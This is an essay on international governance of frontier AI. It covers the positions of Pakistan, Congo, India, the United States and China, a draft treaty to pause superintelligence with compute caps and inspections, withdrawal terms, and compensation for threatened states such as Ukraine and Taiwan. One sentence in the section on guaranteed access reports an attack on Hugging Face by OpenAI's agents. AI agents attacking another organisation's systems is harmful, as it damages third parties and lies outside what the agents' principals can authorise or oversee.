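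Pakistan asks for restraint on military AI rather than an exemption. In November its ambassador told the Security Council that humans must control decisions on nuclear weapons and that AI must never target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). The rule would suit Pakistan, which relies on its nuclear weapons to deter a much larger Indian army, but it would also make everyone else safer.

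Congo is poorer than Pakistan and is fighting a war on its own territory. At the same Council meeting as Dar, its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards they had little part in shaping (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026). That day, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa told the General Assembly that Congo still faced a war of aggression led by Rwanda through the M23 rebels. Rwanda denies backing them. Suminwa also rejected an arrangement in which Congo mines minerals, partly for AI infrastructure, while the processing, research and most of the profits stay abroad (allAfrica, *'Peace Remains Only a Promise' for Millions in Eastern DR Congo*).

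These demands are for money and a say in the rules, not for more freedom for Congo's army. Congo has some bargaining power because it mines most of the world's cobalt. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so withholding it would slow electric car production long before it slowed AI.

India has put more emphasis on access and its own freedom to build. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, whose seven working groups included one on sharing AI resources more widely and one on safe and trusted AI. In September 2025 it had told the Security Council that AI governance should promote innovation and make the benefits accessible to all (George 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). A year later, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.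 India is asking the leading countries to share AI's benefits without offering to limit its own development. This position is consistent with the principle that those who cause the risk should pay, but it will become harder to defend as Indian companies approach the frontier.

India also has reason to worry that others will control its access to AI. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the previous American administration had put the country in a "second tier" for AI exports, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Kratsios offered India American technology while rejecting any global governance of AI. Trump had repealed the export rule, but the next president could bring back a similar one.

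Kratsios told the Security Council in September that there was "not a reason to pause" the development of superintelligence or to constrain it with new global structures, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He said each government should instead make laws for its own people. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he also credited the United States with working with the leading companies on tests and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Other countries benefit from that work too. But Congo's parliament cannot make laws for OpenAI, so under the American approach most of the world would share the risk without any say in how much to take.

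China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation at the same meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Beijing gives up very little by taking this position while Washington refuses. Nigeria, whose vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," was more hostile to caution than any of the threatened states discussed here.

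### The terms of a draft agreement

No government has proposed detailed terms for sharing the costs of a halt. The fullest draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until people can control it, which they think may take decades.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council. The council would set policy by consensus, approve surprise inspections, and appoint the head of a technical body that ran the system day to day. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. They could invite other countries to join the council's discussions or, later, the council itself. The council's members would also pay for the regular budget.

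All other members would have to accept strict limits on training and hardware:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- Any training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> calculations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Members would also have to report the training code and data in advance.
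- Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. They would tell the technical body where the chips were and update the list every 90 days.
- Members would have to stop research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

In return, they would be safer from superintelligence and could keep using existing AI. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but countries outside the agreement would get none. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering countries "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" to encourage them to join, and using economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. The offer is vague, especially about what "security" would mean for a country at war.

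The draft's funding arrangement is fair by all three principles, because the two countries that cause most of the risk and can best afford to pay would do so. The United States would also give up its technological lead. But the two countries' control over others is close to what Dar warned against. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects where AI power already lies, and that a small council can act quickly. Speed is a good reason to let the technical body tighten a limit in an emergency, which it could do for 30 days without the council's approval, but not to give two governments the final say over who may buy chipmaking equipment.

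The gatekeepers would at least have to obey the limits themselves. India considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory because it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. The draft, by contrast, would let nobody build superintelligence. But models from before the agreement would stay legal, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the new limit by mid-2025, so the United States could keep using its best models while India could not train equally capable ones.

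Ukraine could probably accept the limits on training. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> calculations takes 16 H100s about a week, and the small recognition programs in drones should need far less, so Ukraine could train them without anyone's permission. A larger model for analysing intelligence would be a problem, because inspectors from China, Russia's most important partner, could refuse to approve it. They could also examine its code and data, which might include Ukrainian battlefield records. The draft allows exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles but does not list defence among them. The technical body could add other activities it judged safe, subject to both vetoes.

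Taiwan would have to trust its adversary even more. Because of its disputed status, Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection without becoming a full party, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its chip factories would then be central to the system, but Taiwan would have no vote in it, while Beijing would have a veto. This is the largest burden the draft places on any threatened state without compensation.

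### When the limits would end

The burden of a limit also depends on how long it lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier weapons and environmental treaties end. None specified when it would have achieved its purpose and could lapse. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train a model. He suggests that they raise the cap in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. He wants the conditions for raising it to reflect the real danger, leave governments enough freedom that they don't break the agreement, and be easy to verify, in that order of priority. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but AI may still be dangerous on that date, and companies could use the waiting time to prepare to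 race. A council of experts could judge the danger better but might disagree with governments about which dangers matter most.

He recommends keeping the cap in place for a fixed period and having the members set up a new organization at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing it afterwards. Poorer countries would have reason to want a role in the organization from the beginning, since whoever sets the conditions decides how long everyone else waits for better models.

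A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period by imagining a country outside the agreement that obtained enough chips to catch up with the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider finished building.

The withdrawal clause would be most useful to the United States, which could start training larger models again. It would do very little for Ukraine, because leaving would not give Ukraine a frontier model of its own, and an invasion can move much faster than a construction project. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, leaving would also cut Ukraine off from new chips. A temporary waiver for particular defence systems would help more, provided it expired automatically unless the other members renewed it.

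### Four forms of compensation

Compensation should make up for what a country loses by accepting limits on AI, and threatened states would lose different things. Ukraine would mainly wait longer for foreign models, while Taiwan might have to let others control its most valuable export, semiconductors.

A **defence exemption** would let a threatened state keep developing military AI. Other countries would give up little by granting it, but a company that wanted to train a forbidden model could do the work under contract to an exempt defence ministry. Many governments would also claim to be under threat. India and Pakistan, which together have about a fifth of the world's people, could each point to the other. The best reply is again a size limit, which the draft agreement in effect provides by leaving only small training runs unrestricted. For somewhat larger systems, Ukraine could ask for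 inspectors from a neutral country instead of China. But a size limit strict enough to stop companies from exploiting the exemption would let Ukraine do only what it can already do, so this kind of exemption prevents a loss without making up for slower access to foreign models.

**Guaranteed access** to frontier models would address that loss directly, but a government can revoke access overnight, as the American cut-off in June 2026 showed. A second supplier would make a cut-off less damaging. The Business Times reports that Clément Delangue told the Security Council his company, Hugging Face, used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Ukraine could also ask for a copy of a model to run on its own computers, where no foreign official could switch it off.

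A copy in Ukraine would be exposed to Russian spies as well as missiles. Running a large model for a whole government would probably take more than 16 H100s, so the draft agreement would require Ukraine to reveal the site's location to a technical body that answers partly to Beijing. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of leaving an airport with scheduled international flights. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights when Russia invaded, so a site in Kharkiv probably wouldn't qualify. A data centre in Poland would be safer and easier to inspect, but Ukraine would then depend on Poland's government as well as the supplier's. An older model in Ukraine could serve as a reserve, because its theft would do less harm.

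For low-income countries, **shared benefits** would be more useful than either of these. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would urge the General Assembly to create a Global Fund for AI to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said it was "crystal clear" that the fund would be created but gave no amounts, according to Dawn's *Don’t let AI shape humanity’s future*.

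The Straits Times reports an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI could, under the right circumstances, add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. This gives a rough idea of how much money a slowdown might require. If the gain came evenly and depended entirely on new models, a one-year delay would leave the region's economy about 0.4 per cent smaller each year than it would otherwise have been. That is about $8 billion a year, since the region produces roughly $2 trillion annually. The true loss would probably be much smaller, because much of the gain should come from using existing models. The countries that lead in AI could easily afford sums like this.

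The main objection is that rich countries often pay late. In 2009 they promised developing countries $100 billion a year for climate policy by 2020, but they didn't reach that amount until 2022. A fund can work better when it pays for specific costs. Since the early 1990s, the Montreal Protocol's fund has covered the extra cost to poorer countries of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India joined the protocol only after its members had agreed to create the fund. An AI fund could compensate a Congolese hospital for the difference between the tools it would have received and the ones it has to use during a slowdown, though that difference would be harder to measure than the price of a refrigerant.

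Money could help Ukraine too. $1 billion would buy more than 300,000 interceptor drones at $3,000 each. Interceptors that have already arrived cannot be withdrawn, unlike a promise of future support.

A **security guarantee** would offer the most, but the failure of the Budapest Memorandum gives threatened states good reason to distrust one. A new guarantee could be stronger, with allied troops in the country or weapons delivered before the limits began. It could also let the threatened state suspend its side of the bargain if the guarantors did not act. These conditions would address much of the distrust, but they would place a heavy burden on the guarantors. No country is likely to risk war with Russia in return for Ukraine's agreement to wait a few months for a frontier AI model, though Ukraine may deserve such a guarantee for other reasons.

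Taiwan could ask for more because its cooperation is worth more. But China would have to approve the whole agreement, and it would hardly accept one that included an American promise to defend the island. Taiwan's best protection may be to make only concessions it can reverse. Ukraine could not recover the warheads it sent to Russia, but Taiwan could end inspections or resume chip sales if China blockaded it. That option would give Beijing a reason to keep its word for as long as it wanted the agreement to last.

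A reasonable package for Ukraine would therefore exempt its small defence systems from restrictions, guarantee early access to new models with a reserve copy, and pay for some air defence. Congo would need money and a vote in any body that sets the rules. Nobody is offering either package, and the American government rejects the agreement that would make them necessary. Other rich countries could start paying without the United States. Norway helped launch the call for control of frontier AI and has a sovereign wealth fund worth about $2 trillion, so it could easily afford to contribute to a global fund.

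### People who had no say

The complaint so far has been that caution burdens threatened states unfairly. But when a threatened state refuses caution, the harm may fall on other people, who also had no say in the decision. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her demand applies to Ukraine's choices as well as America's. If Ukraine perfected a cheap drone that chose its own targets, and the design later spread to militias in eastern Congo, villagers there would suffer the consequences of a decision made in Kyiv.

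This complaint is serious when applied to autonomous weapons, which spread easily. For frontier AI, it is weak against Ukraine but strong against the United States. Guterres said of AI in general that "an experiment is being run on our own societies", without a plan or consent. American companies are running most of that experiment.

Ukraine can also reply that other countries decided how many air-defence missiles to send it, and that each missile they withheld gave it another reason to build weapons that act on their own. If people elsewhere would be safer without those weapons, the principle that beneficiaries should pay suggests that they should help Ukraine defend itself in some other way.

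Compensation for caution needs a limit, or states could demand money for refraining from things they had no right to do. A factory can fairly ask for help with the cost of a cleaner process, but it cannot charge its neighbours for not poisoning their well. Ukraine already has a duty to other countries not to sell autonomous weapons to buyers who would use them against civilians, so it deserves no payment for refraining. If other countries asked Ukraine to give up an interceptor that protects Kyiv and endangers almost nobody else, they would owe it a replacement that worked at least as well, and they should deliver the replacement before Ukraine gives up the interceptor.
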